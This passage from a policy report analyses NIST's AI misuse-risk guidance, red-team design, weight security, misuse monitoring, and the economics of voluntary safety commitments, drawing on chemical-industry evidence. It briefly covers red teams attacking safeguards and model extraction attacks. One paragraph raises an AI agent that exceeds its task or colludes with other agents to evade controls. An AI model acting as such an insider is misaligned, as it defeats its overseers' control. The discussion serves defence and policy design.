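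The company might protect against insiders by letting only a few employees access the weights, or by requiring two people to approve any access. The institute also suggested logging how employees use models with sufficiently severe risks, since employees could misuse a model without stealing anything. It recommended protections designed for AI as well, such as blocking unusually large data transfers out of the company, because the weights of a large model are a very big file.

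Objective 3 applies only "if necessary". A company that intends to publish its weights has little reason to guard them closely, and even a private model may not need the strongest protection. The institute thought basic restrictions would be enough for many chemical and biological risks, because the people they need to keep out are unsophisticated. They may not be enough for cyber misuse, because the people who want the model may be professional hackers, including some who work for states.

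The institute's advice on model theft is unusually firm. If a company relies on keeping a model secret to manage the model's risks, the institute advised it to develop the model only when it has sufficiently reduced the risk of theft. If that risk increases, the company should adjust or halt development until the risk is under control. The company still decides what counts as sufficient, but the advice covers even models it never intends to release.

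Someone can copy a model without stealing its weights. In an extraction attack, they send the model many requests and use the answers to reconstruct it or train another. The institute listed these attacks among the threats that developers should guard against. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, accused Moonshot of improving Kimi K3 in roughly this way with answers from Anthropic's model Fable. Securing the weights doesn't prevent extraction, so developers also have to watch for suspicious patterns in how paying customers use their models.

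The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) asked NIST to treat the model itself as a possible insider threat. An AI agent with legitimate access to a company's systems might go beyond its task or work with other agents to get around controls. This threat doesn't fit well in a guideline on deliberate misuse by people, but many of the same precautions apply. For example, an agent with one employee's permissions can't copy the weights if no single employee can.

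### Practice 4.2: what makes a red team informative

A company can trust its 80% figure only if capable people have tried hard to prove it wrong. Under Practice 4.2, a red team tries to get past the safeguards as an attacker would. A weak team with a vague task and little time will find few problems, and the company may take this as evidence that the safeguards work.

The red team needs a clearly defined task and a measure of success. For example, the task could be to obtain 50 convincing scam messages, each adapted to a different target, without having an account blocked. "See whether the model can help with fraud" is too vague. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also recommended giving the team incentives to succeed. A company might, for instance, pay a bonus for each attack method that works.

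If the real misuse is too dangerous or unethical to attempt, the red team can use a substitute task that is at least as easy. If the team fails at the substitute, criminals will probably struggle with the real misuse, but the company learns very little from a failure at a harder task.

The institute listed independence from the developer among the factors to consider in choosing a team, along with expertise, diverse perspectives and a lack of conflicting incentives. Employees may not look hard for problems that would delay a launch their colleagues want. But the institute didn't recommend that every team include outsiders. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, wanted it to do so explicitly, and to encourage developers to let independent evaluators test a model before release. The group accepted that outsiders might need to see sensitive information, and proposed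 protections against leaks rather than using only staff. It also wanted developers to consult social scientists, who may know more than engineers about how criminals behave.

The red team should know at least as much about the safeguards as a real attacker would, and the company should remove legal obstacles, for example by waiving the terms of service that forbid such attacks. The team should also try different levels of access, from an ordinary account to the model's weights, to find the lowest level at which it succeeds. The company should spend its money on security if the team can succeed only with the weights, but it needs a better filter if an ordinary account is enough.

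Time is usually where the imitation breaks down. Suppose that a skilled person has a 5% chance of finding a way round the filter in any given week. Five people working for two weeks put in ten person-weeks and have about a 40% chance of finding at least one:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

After release, criminals might put in 100 person-weeks between them, which would give the filter a more than 99% chance of failing, even though the red team would probably have found nothing. This simple calculation assumes that each week is an independent attempt, but the gap is so large that the conclusion doesn't depend much on the details.

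No company can hire as many testers as there are attackers, so the institute recommended making the team's job easier, for example by giving it extra access or dividing a difficult task into parts. The fraud team might receive a description of how the filter works. If the team still can't get past the filter after two weeks, that is stronger evidence that the filter works than if it had failed without the description. The company should also consider how quickly it could respond if somebody published a method of attack, since other criminals could then use it.

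### Objective 5: residual risk and the margin of safety

Under Objective 5, the company adopts safeguards in proportion to the risk, estimates what risk remains, and decides whether to release the model. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advised companies to rely on a safeguard only if they have evidence from red-teaming or experience with similar models that it works. If a company adds safeguards in response to a test, it should consider testing again, because a new filter may have new weaknesses.

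In the fraud example, the residual risk is 4 cases a year if the safeguards stop 80% of the 20 added frauds. If criminals adapt after release and the safeguards stop only 50%, the residual risk rises to 10, above the company's tolerance of 8.

| Share of added frauds stopped | Residual risk | Within the tolerance of 8? |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | Yes |
| 60% | 8 | Just |
| 50% | 10 | No |
| 0% (for example, after theft of the weights) | 20 | No |

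The release decision therefore depends on the margin of safety, a buffer for errors in the estimate and for what attackers may learn later. The company estimates 4 cases and tolerates 8, which leaves a margin of 4. If it allows for attackers adapting, it needs a margin of 6 and should delay the release, improve the safeguards or offer the model to fewer people.

The institute recommended that developers consider such a margin and make it larger when the risk is more severe or less certain. It didn't suggest a size or a method for calculating one. A company could decide that the two outcomes are equally likely, take the average of 4 and 10, and release the model because 7 is below 8. A more cautious company with the same evidence could plan for the worse outcome and delay, and both would be following the draft. Averaging may be reasonable for fraud, since one bad year is not a disaster, but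 planning for the worse outcome makes much more sense for a biological weapon, where a single case could kill thousands of people.

A limited release lets the company find out how quickly criminals adapt, rather than guess, before it offers the model to everybody. If it offers the model to a quarter of its customers and fraud falls in proportion, there would be only 5 added cases a year even if the safeguards failed completely. That estimate is optimistic, because fraudsters will try hard to be among the chosen customers. The institute suggested looking for deployments like this, which provide real-world evidence without creating significant risks. A company that publishes its model's weights can do this only before publication, through its own servers.

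### Objective 6: finding misuse and learning from researchers

After release, the company can begin to find out whether criminals have adapted. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommended automated monitoring, with people checking the conversations that the software flags. To see why both are needed, suppose that customers have a million conversations a day, 100 of which involve fraud, and that the software catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate conversations. Only 90 of the roughly 10,090 flagged conversations would be fraudulent, so a company that banned every flagged customer would mostly ban innocent people.

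Checking those conversations means reading what customers wrote, which may be very private. The institute asked companies to maintain users' privacy and suggested that automated scanning before any human check can help, presumably because people then read only the flagged conversations. The Center for Democracy & Technology wanted a clearer statement that monitoring doesn't justify indiscriminate access to conversations, and recommended techniques that show the developer only anonymous, aggregated data. Such data can reveal that a new kind of scam is spreading, but the company still needs other monitoring to connect the scam to an account and ban the person behind it.

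A company that finds misuse needs to know who is responsible for responding and what they can do. The institute suggested planning for new kinds of misuse and, where the risk justifies it, practising emergency responses. It also asked companies to plan how misuse would affect their later decisions, especially when they can't reduce access to the current model. That advice matters most to developers of open models, who may only be able to apply what they learn to their next release.

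The Institute for Security and Technology proposed adding a Practice 6.6, under which companies would track which misuse they detect, which misuse they initially miss, and why some of their mitigations fail. The draft already recommended testing the detection software periodically, but the new practice would also cover the response to misuse. In the fraud example, the company would learn whether its safeguards now stop 80% or 50% of cases. To do so, it would need reports from banks, victims or the police as well as its own logs, because the logs don't flag the frauds it misses.

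Outside researchers can find weaknesses too, but someone who tests a scam filter looks like a scammer and usually breaks the terms of service. The U.S. AI Safety Institute therefore recommended a safe harbour, a company's public promise not to sue researchers or restrict their accounts if they act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Vetted researchers might also get a version with fewer safeguards. The draft also recommends bounties for reported flaws and protection for employees and others who raise concerns.

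A safe harbour places little burden on the company, but the company still writes the rules. If the rules require a researcher to keep a flaw secret until the company fixes it, and the company never does, the public may not learn of the flaw. The draft recommends that the rules cover how to share flaws with the public as well as the developer, but it gives no deadline.

### Objective 7: transparency and incident reports

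Objective 7 would let people outside the company see some of this work. The U.S. AI Safety Institute asked developers to publish regular transparency reports covering their test methods and results, their safeguards, relevant information about training data, and how they make release decisions. A new major version would be a natural time for an update. Companies can leave out details that would endanger the public or make a safeguard ineffective. This exception is reasonable, because fraudsters could use a detailed description of a filter to get around it, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company left something out for safety or to avoid embarrassment.

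The institute recommended that companies collect verified reports of misuse in a standard format and share them with incident databases and other developers. Each company decides which events to report. If one company reported every successful fraud it learned about and another reported only frauds worth more than a million dollars, the second would look safer. Some statutes now require incident reports, which removes part of this discretion.

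The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) responded to the first draft by asking for an incident reporting mechanism. The second draft describes what each company should do but doesn't set up a common place to send reports. The center also asked for separate advice on open and closed models. The second draft mentions public weights in several places, but developers of open models still have to work out which practices apply to them.

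### Which records an outsider could check

The draft suggests records for each of its 20 practices. These records are the best basis it offers for checking a developer, because they turn general advice into documents whose existence can be checked. The right-hand column assumes that an outsider can see the records.

| Practice | Suggested records | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Forecast capabilities | Models used for comparison; expected differences | The forecast, against later test results |
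| 1.2 Threat profiles | List of profiles; how the company chose them; plan for updates | That the list exists, but not whether coverage is "adequate" |
| 1.3 Assess risks | Assessment for each profile; past predictions against outcomes | Past predictions, where data on harm exist |
| 2.1 Match mitigations to capabilities | Criteria for "proportionate" mitigations; why they are adequate | Whether the company followed its own criteria |
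| 2.2 Make a plan | Planned mitigations; steps if they prove inadequate; plans for updates | Whether the company took those steps |
| 3.1 Assess the risk of theft | Summary of evidence, including break-in tests | The summary, against the testers' reports |
| 3.2 Secure the model | Summary of security measures | Compliance with any standard it names, given access |
| 4.1 Test capabilities | Tasks, results, sample data, methods and limitations | The results, by repeating the tests |
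| 4.2 Red-team safeguards | Goal, team, resources, access, time, results and the team's feedback | Most of it, by asking the team |
| 5.1 Add safeguards | List of safeguards; evidence that they work | Some of it, by attacking the product |
| 5.2 Assess residual risk | Level of access and assessed risk for each deployment | The access, but hardly the risk |
| 5.3 Decide on release | Reasons for judging the risk "adequately managed" | Whether the reasons fit the other records |
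| 6.1 Monitor misuse | Monitoring methods for each channel; how the company tests them | Little without access to the systems |
| 6.2 Respond to incidents | Summary of the process and who is responsible | That a process exists; its quality after an incident |
| 6.3 Receive reports | Reporting policies; an internal list of weaknesses | The policies |
| 6.4 Protect researchers | Disclosure and safe-harbour policies; promise not to sue; process for special access | The policies, and whether the company keeps to them |
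| 6.5 Pay bounties | Terms and how to submit a flaw | The terms, and whether the company pays |
| 7.1 Publish transparency reports | The report | That it exists and what it covers |
| 7.2 Share information | Who receives what kind of information | The list, by asking the recipients |
| 7.3 Report incidents | Description of the process, with an example | The process, but not whether reports are complete |

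A few of these records, such as the transparency report and the policies for researchers, are easy to check because they are meant for the public. Outsiders need the company's cooperation to check most of the others. The U.S. AI Safety Institute described the records as useful for "internal record-keeping or external information sharing", so a company can keep many of them to itself. Practice 7.2 recommends sharing at least this much detail with other developers and businesses in the supply chain, but only "as appropriate". A company may also use different practices if it documents them similarly and explains why they work at least as well.

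The red-teaming records are probably the most valuable for verification because they contain facts that don't depend on the company's opinion, such as how many people took part, how long they had and what access they received. If the fraud company's records show that five people worked for two weeks, an outsider can compare that with what criminals are likely to do and ask the team whether it agrees with the company's summary. The records also include the team's interpretation of the result, which makes it harder for the company to present a failed attack as proof of safety.

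The record for the release decision is the weakest. "Adequate", "proportionate" and "appropriate" have no fixed meaning in the draft, and the company measures the risk against its own tolerance. An auditor who saw a residual risk of 4 and a tolerance of 8 could confirm that the risk was within the tolerance. To dispute the decision, the auditor would have to show that the 80% figure was wrong or that the company should have allowed for adaptation, and the draft gives no standard for either.

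The Center for Democracy & Technology warned that vague or high-level documents often fail to serve their purpose. It asked NIST to explain what each document is for, since notes for a company's engineers need a different format from a report for outsiders. It also wanted developers to consult the people who would use each document. It suggested that hosting platforms such as Hugging Face set norms for documentation, as they have for other descriptions of models. A platform could give developers of open models a standard form to fill in before uploading the weights.

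Clearer purposes would help, but a record with a clear purpose can still be impossible to check. NIST could have kept its flexible wording and asked companies to attach numbers. The fraud company would write down its tolerance of 8, its estimate of 4, the 80% behind that estimate, and how far it expects the 80% to fall after release. An outsider could then see that a fall below 60% would put the company over its tolerance, and could compare that figure with what happened to the filters on earlier models.

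## Incentives to keep voluntary promises, in theory and in other industries

Red-teaming a model, securing its weights and delaying its launch all cost money, and outsiders often can't tell whether a company has done any of them. Economists have modelled when companies would keep promises that are costly and hard to verify. They have also studied what happened to such promises in other industries, especially chemicals, where a large voluntary programme has run since the late 1980s.

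### The case for voluntary guidance and the case against it

Voluntary guidance is quick to introduce. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, note that environmental officials like voluntary programmes partly because these programmes don't need an act of Congress. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, included many activities years before the law covered them. Government rules covered only 13% of the programme's activities in 1988, but 75% by 2002.

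Voluntary guidance is also easier to revise than a statute. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) points out that regulators often can't know the risks of a new technology until many people use it, when it may be too late to control. A legislature that acts early will therefore get some things wrong. The U.S. AI Safety Institute could move the parameter count into a footnote by publishing a new text, but a statute built around that number would have needed an amendment.

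Voluntary standards can also reach firms in more countries than any national legislature can. By 2018, more than 300,000 firms in 171 countries had adopted ISO 14001, a voluntary standard for environmental management (Aragón-Correa, Marcus and Vogel, 2020, *The Effects of Mandatory and Voluntary Regulatory Pressures on Firms' Environmental Strategies*).

Finally, companies may be more open with a government that can't punish them. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) observed that firms may hesitate to audit themselves because regulators may penalise the violations they disclose. An AI company has the same reason to keep quiet about a failed safeguard. Regulators need this openness because they see little on their own. Between 1996 and 1998, environmental regulators inspected fewer than 1% of the 122,226 large regulated facilities in the United States for all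 three main types of pollution.

The case against voluntary guidance is that companies under pressure first cut the costly steps that nobody can see. Customers notice a missing feature, but not that one employee can copy the model's weights without a colleague's approval. Weight security is also among the weaker areas in what AI companies publish. Competition makes this worse. If two companies each promise six weeks of red-teaming and one quietly stops after a week, it reaches customers five weeks earlier, and the other has to lose business or cut its own tests short.

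*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three related problems. Companies with poor records may join a programme to deflect criticism (adverse selection). Members may fail to do what it requires (moral hazard). Companies that do nothing may still benefit when the industry's reputation improves (free riding).

Much of the case for voluntary guidance rests on the quality of the rules, but critics question whether companies follow them. A voluntary guideline can be better than any law a legislature would have passed and still achieve less if companies don't follow it.

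### When it pays to keep a promise

A company that cares only about money will keep a promise if:

probability of detection × sanction > gain from skipping

Suppose a company can save $5 million by skipping a round of tests, and outsiders have a 50% chance of finding out. To deter the company, the sanction has to exceed $10 million, because 50% of $10 million is $5 million. If the chance of detection is only 5%, the sanction has to exceed $100 million.

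Real fines can be far too small to deter violations. The median fine for environmental violations that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) penalised in 2008 was $2,300, according to Aragón-Correa and colleagues. Even if the agency caught every violation, a fine of that size would deter only those worth less than $2,300 to the company.

Breaking a voluntary commitment carries no fine, but it can still be expensive because customers may leave, employees may resign, and legislators may decide that the industry needs a law. These consequences have different probabilities, so the company has to estimate the expected cost of each one before adding them up. The numbers below are invented.

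| Consequence of skipping the tests | Probability | Cost to the company | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The press finds out and customers leave | 20% | $15 million | $3 million |
| Employees notice and some resign | 80% | $2 million | $1.6 million |
| Legislators pass a stricter law because of it | 1% | $20 million | $0.2 million |
| Total | | | $4.8 million |

The company would gain slightly by skipping the tests, since $4.8 million is less than $5 million. If better monitoring raised the chance of press coverage from 20% to 25%, the total would rise to $5.55 million and the company would run them. But if a competitor were about to launch and the tests would cost the company $10 million in lost sales, it would skip them even with better monitoring.

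Employees see things that outsiders don't, so protecting staff who raise concerns, as the NIST draft recommends, is one of the easier ways to make a promise credible. Vague wording, such as "adequate" testing, makes a promise less credible because a breach is hard to prove.

Delay also weakens a sanction. Aragón-Correa and colleagues note that Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions went undiscovered for five years or more, and the legal process then took a long time. A manager who expects to have changed jobs by then may not worry much about the sanction.

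They also list incentives to self-disclose among the factors that determine whether enforcement works. Suppose the sanction is $12 million and the chance of detection is 50%. A company that has already broken its promise expects to lose $6 million by staying silent, so it will confess if the sanction after confessing is less than $6 million. A government can therefore encourage openness by reducing penalties for companies that come forward, without giving up penalties altogether.

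### A formal model of safety promises in an AI race

Han and colleagues studied a race between two AI teams, each of which works either safely or unsafely throughout. In each round, a safe team incurs a cost *c* and completes one step of development, while an unsafe team avoids the cost and completes *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. The teams also divide a small market benefit *b* each round in proportion to their speed. The first team to complete *W* steps wins a large prize *B*, and teams that finish together share it. But with probability *p*, an unsafe team suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned.

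In their main examples, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5, *b* = 4, *W* = 100 and *B* = 10,000. If the risk of disaster is 50%, their formulas give a team these average payoffs per round:

| | Other team is safe | Other team is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 76.2 | 38.5 |

If two teams both work safely, they split the prize over 100 rounds, so each earns 50 per round plus a little from the market. An unsafe team racing a safe one wins the whole prize in two-thirds of the time, but has a 50% chance of losing it. A team earns more by working unsafely whatever the other team does, even though each would earn more per round if both worked safely (51) than if neither did (38.5).

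Whether such a conflict arises depends on the risk of disaster. Since the prize is so much larger than *b* and *c*, they hardly affect the answer. Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if:

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33% when *s* = 1.5

Han and colleagues assume that teams tend to copy whichever teams earn more. Safe work then spreads without any outside pressure only if:

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*), which is 78% when *s* = 1.5

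When the risk is between 33% and 78%, the teams would be better off if they all worked safely, but they tend towards unsafe work. Below 33%, the teams earn more as a group by taking the risk. A regulator who punishes all unsafe work helps in the middle range but, if the punishment is effective, also stops risk-taking that is beneficial in the model. To avoid this, the regulator would have to know the risk in advance.

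Han and colleagues propose letting the teams make promises instead. Before the race, each team can offer to work safely, which slightly reduces its payoff, and the agreement takes effect only if both teams offer. If a team then works unsafely, either the other team or an outside institution slows it down. Teams that made no promise face no punishment. A team that punishes the other also slows itself down somewhat.

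The researchers then simulated a population of 100 teams with five strategies. Some teams promise and keep their word but don't punish cheats. Others do the same and also punish cheats. A third group promises and then cheats. The last two groups never promise, but one works safely anyway while the other takes risks openly.

When the risk of disaster was low, the open risk-takers dominated. At intermediate risks, the teams that punish cheats dominated, and at high risks most teams worked safely without promising. The option to promise thus increased safety more than punishment alone where safety was needed, without discouraging risk-taking elsewhere. It worked largely because the punishers work safely only when the other team has promised too, so a team can't exploit them by refusing to promise. The results were similar when an institution did the punishing. But when punishing a cheat slowed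 the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survived.

This is a good argument for contracts that companies are free to refuse but are penalized for breaking, and a much weaker one for the promises made at the White House and in Seoul, which carry no penalty. The model also assumes that cheats always get caught. Suppose instead that an institution catches only some cheats, at the start of the race, and cuts the speed of those it catches from 1.5 to 0.5. With a 50% risk of disaster, a cheat racing an honest team earns about 0.7 per round if caught and 76.2 if not. An honest team earns 51, so cheating earns more on average if the chance of detection is below about a third.

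A more basic problem is that the model includes only the teams' own earnings. In the model, a disaster wipes out the careless team's profits and harms nobody else, which is why a 33% chance of disaster can be acceptable in it. If somebody uses an AI model to help make a biological weapon, nearly all of the harm falls on people outside the company. Including their losses would shrink the range in which risk-taking is beneficial and weaken the case for letting companies opt out.

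*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally leads the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value of its investment. For example, if a $5 million filter would save the product firms $8 million but the provider could earn only $3 million more by raising its prices, it wouldn't build the filter. Most of the advice in NIST AI 800-1 is for the provider, whose incentives are weaker in this analysis.

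### Responsible Care: a programme without sanctions

The US chemical industry created Responsible Care after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main trade association made the programme a condition of membership. The programme had six codes with over 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress. The pollution code set a goal of "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount, much as the NIST draft leaves the tolerable level of risk to each developer. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a member for breaking the codes.

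King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this worked. They used the emissions data that 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, had to report to the EPA between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production.

Dirtier companies were more likely to join the programme. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members, and in King and Lenox's simpler analyses they improved more slowly. That difference was small, about a tenth of the typical variation between firms and years, and was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for permanent differences between firms. They found no evidence that the programme reduced members' emissions and only weak evidence that it slowed their improvement.

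The industry as a whole did cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. From 1990, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for members. This may be because the programme drew critics' attention to the companies outside it. Or members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked worse than they were, though this would matter less if their reporting habits stayed the same over time.

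Emissions data were public throughout, so a complete lack of monitoring can't explain the programme's failure. Membership may even have weakened the reputational sanction. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company harmed other chemical companies more after a major crisis, and less after the industry set up its programme. Together with the emissions results, this suggests that the programme protected the industry's reputation without making its members cleaner. AI companies that sign a pledge might similarly face less suspicion whether or not they keep it.

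Membership has a better record on accidents than on pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. A different method, which compared members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. A plausible reason for the better record is that companies have more to gain from preventing accidents, since an explosion destroys their own equipment and attracts wide attention.

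If the same pattern holds for AI, companies will probably be better at preventing failures that embarrass them immediately than at preventing misuse that nobody traces back to their models.

### What outside certification added

From 2005, Responsible Care required its members to obtain certification from independent auditors, much as critics of the early programme had asked. The new requirement let researchers compare members with non-members before and after the change.

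*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that third-party certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same period.

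The most likely explanation is what the auditors checked. Certification required a management system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but not any particular level of emissions, as Vidovic and colleagues explained in their 2013 draft. An AI audit would have much the same limitation if it confirmed only that a company has a process for assessing misuse risk. Changes in the law may also have hidden some of the programme's effect, because by 2002 the law required non-members to carry out three-quarters of the original activities too.

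ISO 14001 also certifies management systems, and its record is more mixed. Potoski and Prakash examined about 3,700 US facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act and found that those that joined the program spent less time in violation of government rules than they otherwise would have, even after accounting for each facility's past record and the fact that facilities chose to join. Certification cost $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility, but it gave a company a reputation it couldn't easily earn alone.

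Aragón-Correa and colleagues are more critical of ISO 14001. In their review of research in management journals, they report that most studies found certified facilities' emissions to be similar to or worse than those of other facilities. They also cite Prakash and Potoski's 2006 book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, as finding no improvement in compliance beyond what the law required. But according to the book's summary, members on average pollute less and comply better.

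One way to reconcile most of these results is that Potoski and Prakash measured compliance with the law. An auditor who found a violation was warning the company about something a regulator could punish, whereas auditors of Responsible Care were often checking goals that the company had set for itself. The wider review by Aragón-Correa and colleagues supports this reading. They conclude that mandatory rules usually improve environmental performance and that voluntary programmes rarely do so alone but can work well alongside mandatory ones. The evidence for combining them is thin. Only a few of the studies they reviewed looked at both together, although all of those had positive results.

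Auditors' own incentives can affect how accurately they report. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Under this arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some plants, the researchers changed the arrangement to reward accurate reports. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then reduced their pollution. This is the strongest evidence in this section that outside checks can change behaviour, because it comes from an experiment. But an honest report could get these plants penalised for exceeding a legal limit, whereas an honest report on a voluntary promise may have no such consequence.

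### What carries over to AI

The chemical association had about 180 members, while only six companies signed the White House Accord. A small group has an advantage because each company bears a larger share of the damage it does to the industry. Suppose one broken promise raises the expected cost of new regulation by $36 million across the industry. With 180 equal companies, the one that broke its promise bears $200,000 of this. With six, it bears $6 million, more than the $5 million it saved by skipping the tests.

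King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body for the small group of US nuclear companies, was very successful at reducing the risk of accidents. But those companies faced little competition from one another, and they had a powerful regulator. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. AI companies compete fiercely, and the US centre that evaluates their models can't order them to do anything. They would also find it hard to punish one another for breaking a joint agreement, because antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors can impose. King and Lenox concluded that sanctions may have to come from "informed outsiders", such as a regulator, an independent certifier or the press.

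Outsiders will find it harder to become informed about AI than about chemical pollution. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because the law required chemical plants to report their emissions every year. They thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. No such record exists of how often people misuse each AI model, so an AI pledge could fail as badly as Responsible Care did on pollution without anyone being able to show it.

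Fast-changing products are a reason to prefer guidance that is quick to revise. They also make it easier for a company to weaken its promises, as some AI companies have done under competitive pressure, and they make slow checks much less useful. Responsible Care's members renew their certificates every three years, which may be often enough for a chemical plant that runs for decades, but an AI company may replace its main model several times in that time. An audit of the company's management systems would stay relevant for longer than a test of one model, but this kind of audit had no measurable effect in the chemical industry. Outside checks on AI companies would probably have to cover the tests and safeguards for each major model, and they would have to happen before release, when a company that skipped a step still has something to lose.

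## Scores based on what companies publish

There is no record of AI misuse comparable to the chemical industry's emissions data, so researchers checking whether AI companies keep their promises have mostly had to rely on what the companies publish. This is monitoring rather than verification, because the companies supply most of the evidence.

### The eight White House commitments

Seven companies made promises at the White House in July 2023, eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* lists eight promises:

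1. Red-team models, using both staff and outside experts, for misuse, societal risks and threats to national security.
2. Work towards sharing information about risks with other companies and governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders.
4. Give outsiders an incentive to find and report flaws.
5. Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example with watermarks.
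6. Publish reports on significant new models, covering their capabilities, limitations, appropriate uses and safety tests.
7. Prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of these commitments are much more specific than others. Under the third, companies promised to limit access to the weights to people whose jobs require it, to run a programme for detecting insider threats, and to store the weights in a secure environment. Under the seventh, they "commit generally" to several aims, including protecting children.

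The companies intended the promises to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. The promises about particular models originally covered only models more powerful than any on the market, but from September they covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best. Without this change, a company that trailed the leaders could have signed without ever releasing a model the promises covered.

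### From eight promises to 480 judgements

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 companies. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They searched the documents by hand and used an AI search tool to find more. A company received a point only if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

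The average company satisfied 16 of the 30 indicators, or 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 (83%) and Apple last with 4 (13%), although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 6 |
| 2. Sharing information | 4 | 53% | 0 |
| 3. Weight security | 3 | 17% or 23% | 11 or 10 |
| 4. Reports of flaws by outsiders | 2 | 34% | 8 |
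| 5. Recognising AI content | 4 | 92% | 1 |
| 6. Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 0 |
| 7. Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 0 |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 5 |

The two figures for weight security differ because of Palantir, which isn't known to develop frontier models. Palantir gets full marks by default in the detailed tables but counts as a zero in the headline figures, which are an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero. The result is poor however Palantir is counted. Without it, the average is 18%, and ten of the other fifteen companies score zero.

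Some of those zeros are less worrying than they look. Anyone could download Meta's flagship model, Llama 3.3, so there was little to gain from stealing it after its release. But the promise covered unreleased weights, so Meta still had to protect the model before then. Anthropic was the only company that described a programme for detecting insider threats.

### How a vague sentence became a test

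The seventh commitment includes a promise to empower "trust and safety teams", the employees who deal with abuse of a company's products. The White House didn't explain what it meant by empowering them. Wang and colleagues required companies to name such a team publicly and show that the team had enough resources and authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. The evidence included safety assessments built into the pre-launch process, and permission for staff to use a full range of tools against malicious users.

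Two careful scorers could still disagree. Salesforce didn't get the point, although it had paid for user researchers to work on trust and responsible AI. One scorer might count this as giving a team resources, while another might say that user researchers aren't a trust and safety team. The criterion also appears in two versions, one requiring resources "and/or" authority and the other requiring both. A well-funded team with no power to delay a launch would meet only the first.

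Two of the researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 76%. About half of the final answers were yes, so two people answering at random would have agreed about half the time, and 76% is roughly halfway between that and full agreement. The whole team then discussed the 117 disputed judgements, an average of seven per company. OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic is small by comparison, so the scores don't show which of the two did better, but they are enough to distinguish either company from Apple.

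The scoring is stricter than the promise in one place. Companies promised to offer bounties for flaws in their AI systems *or* to add those systems to an existing bounty programme. Wang and colleagues scored these as two separate indicators, so a company that did only one got 50%. Adobe seems to have kept the promise in full by extending its existing programme to its image generator. If either action is enough, the average for this commitment rises from 34% to 50%.

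Watermark scoring is more generous. Eight companies received full marks by default because they made no models that generate audio or images. The other eight averaged about 84%. Without these default marks and the ones Palantir received for weight security, the overall average would fall from 53% to about 50%.

### Which results hold up

The scores for public reporting are the most informative, because a company that publishes nothing has failed to do what it promised. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps market them. Only five published safety evaluations that covered severe risks, and only five published results of adversarial testing. Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies to do both. This is the study's best evidence that companies broke their promises, but it isn't conclusive, because the promise applied only to significant new models within its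 scope and companies could withhold results that would have been irresponsible to publish.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. A company could earn two of the 30 points largely by belonging to the Forum, but this accounts for at most 7 of the 34 percentage points between the two averages.

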